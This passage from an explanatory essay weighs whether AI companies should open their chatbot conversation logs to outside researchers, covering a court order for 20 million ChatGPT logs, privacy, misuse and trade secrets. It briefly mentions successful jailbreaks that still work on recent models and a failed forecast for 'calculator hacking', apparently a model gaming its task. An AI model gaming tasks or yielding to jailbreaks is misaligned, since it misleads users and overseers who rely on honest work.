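A court can order much broader disclosure. In the copyright lawsuit that The New York Times and others brought against OpenAI, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI had offered to search the sample itself and supply only the relevant conversations. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The logs go to the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts under a protective order, so safety researchers can't use them.

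The order shows that a company can de-identify and share a sample of 20 million conversations, but it doesn't show that the sample would be safe to publish. If one conversation in 1,000 still contained an identifier, as in the earlier hypothetical log, the sample would include 20,000 conversations with identifiers.

### Whether companies should share more

Privacy is the best reason to keep logs closed. Users wrote to get an answer, and most never agreed to let outside researchers read their messages. Removing names doesn't fully protect them, as the attacks on anonymised interviews showed. Researchers could read the logs on the company's premises, as embedded assessors do, instead of taking copies, but this still exposes users to another reader. They could also receive only counts, but they can't tell from counts alone whether the labels behind them are right.

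Companies also worry about misuse. Anthropic says that some of its safety information could help malicious actors, and a collection of successful jailbreaks certainly would. A company could share such material only with vetted researchers, or release it after fixing the weaknesses. But delay offers limited protection, since old jailbreak tactics still work on some recent models.

Trade secrets are a good reason to withhold details of training methods and computing power, which could help competitors. The argument is much weaker for failure rates, because a rival learns little about how to build a model from knowing how often it gives bad answers to people in distress. Possible embarrassment to the company does not justify keeping such a figure secret, and Apollo's terms accordingly rule out redactions made simply because a finding is unfavourable.

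The main argument for giving outside researchers access to the logs is that companies choose what to measure and when to publish it. Even careful researchers make mistakes that favour their own method. Williams and colleagues found and disclosed that they had miscopied a production rate, but a reader without access to the production figures could not have caught the error. Companies can answer that they publish unflattering results, such as OpenAI's failed forecast for calculator hacking, and that embedded assessors can now check their work. But both practices depend on the company remaining willing, and assessors are not fully independent of a company that approves their staff and access.

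Access to the logs would also help people compare companies, which define and count failures differently. But even complete logs from every company wouldn't make the comparison fair, because a chatbot with more vulnerable users would have harder conversations. A better design would give every model the same public prompts and have several judges grade the replies. Each company would then publish its rate of each kind of failure on the shared prompts and in its own traffic, so that outsiders could see how well the first rate predicts the second without the company releasing users' conversations.
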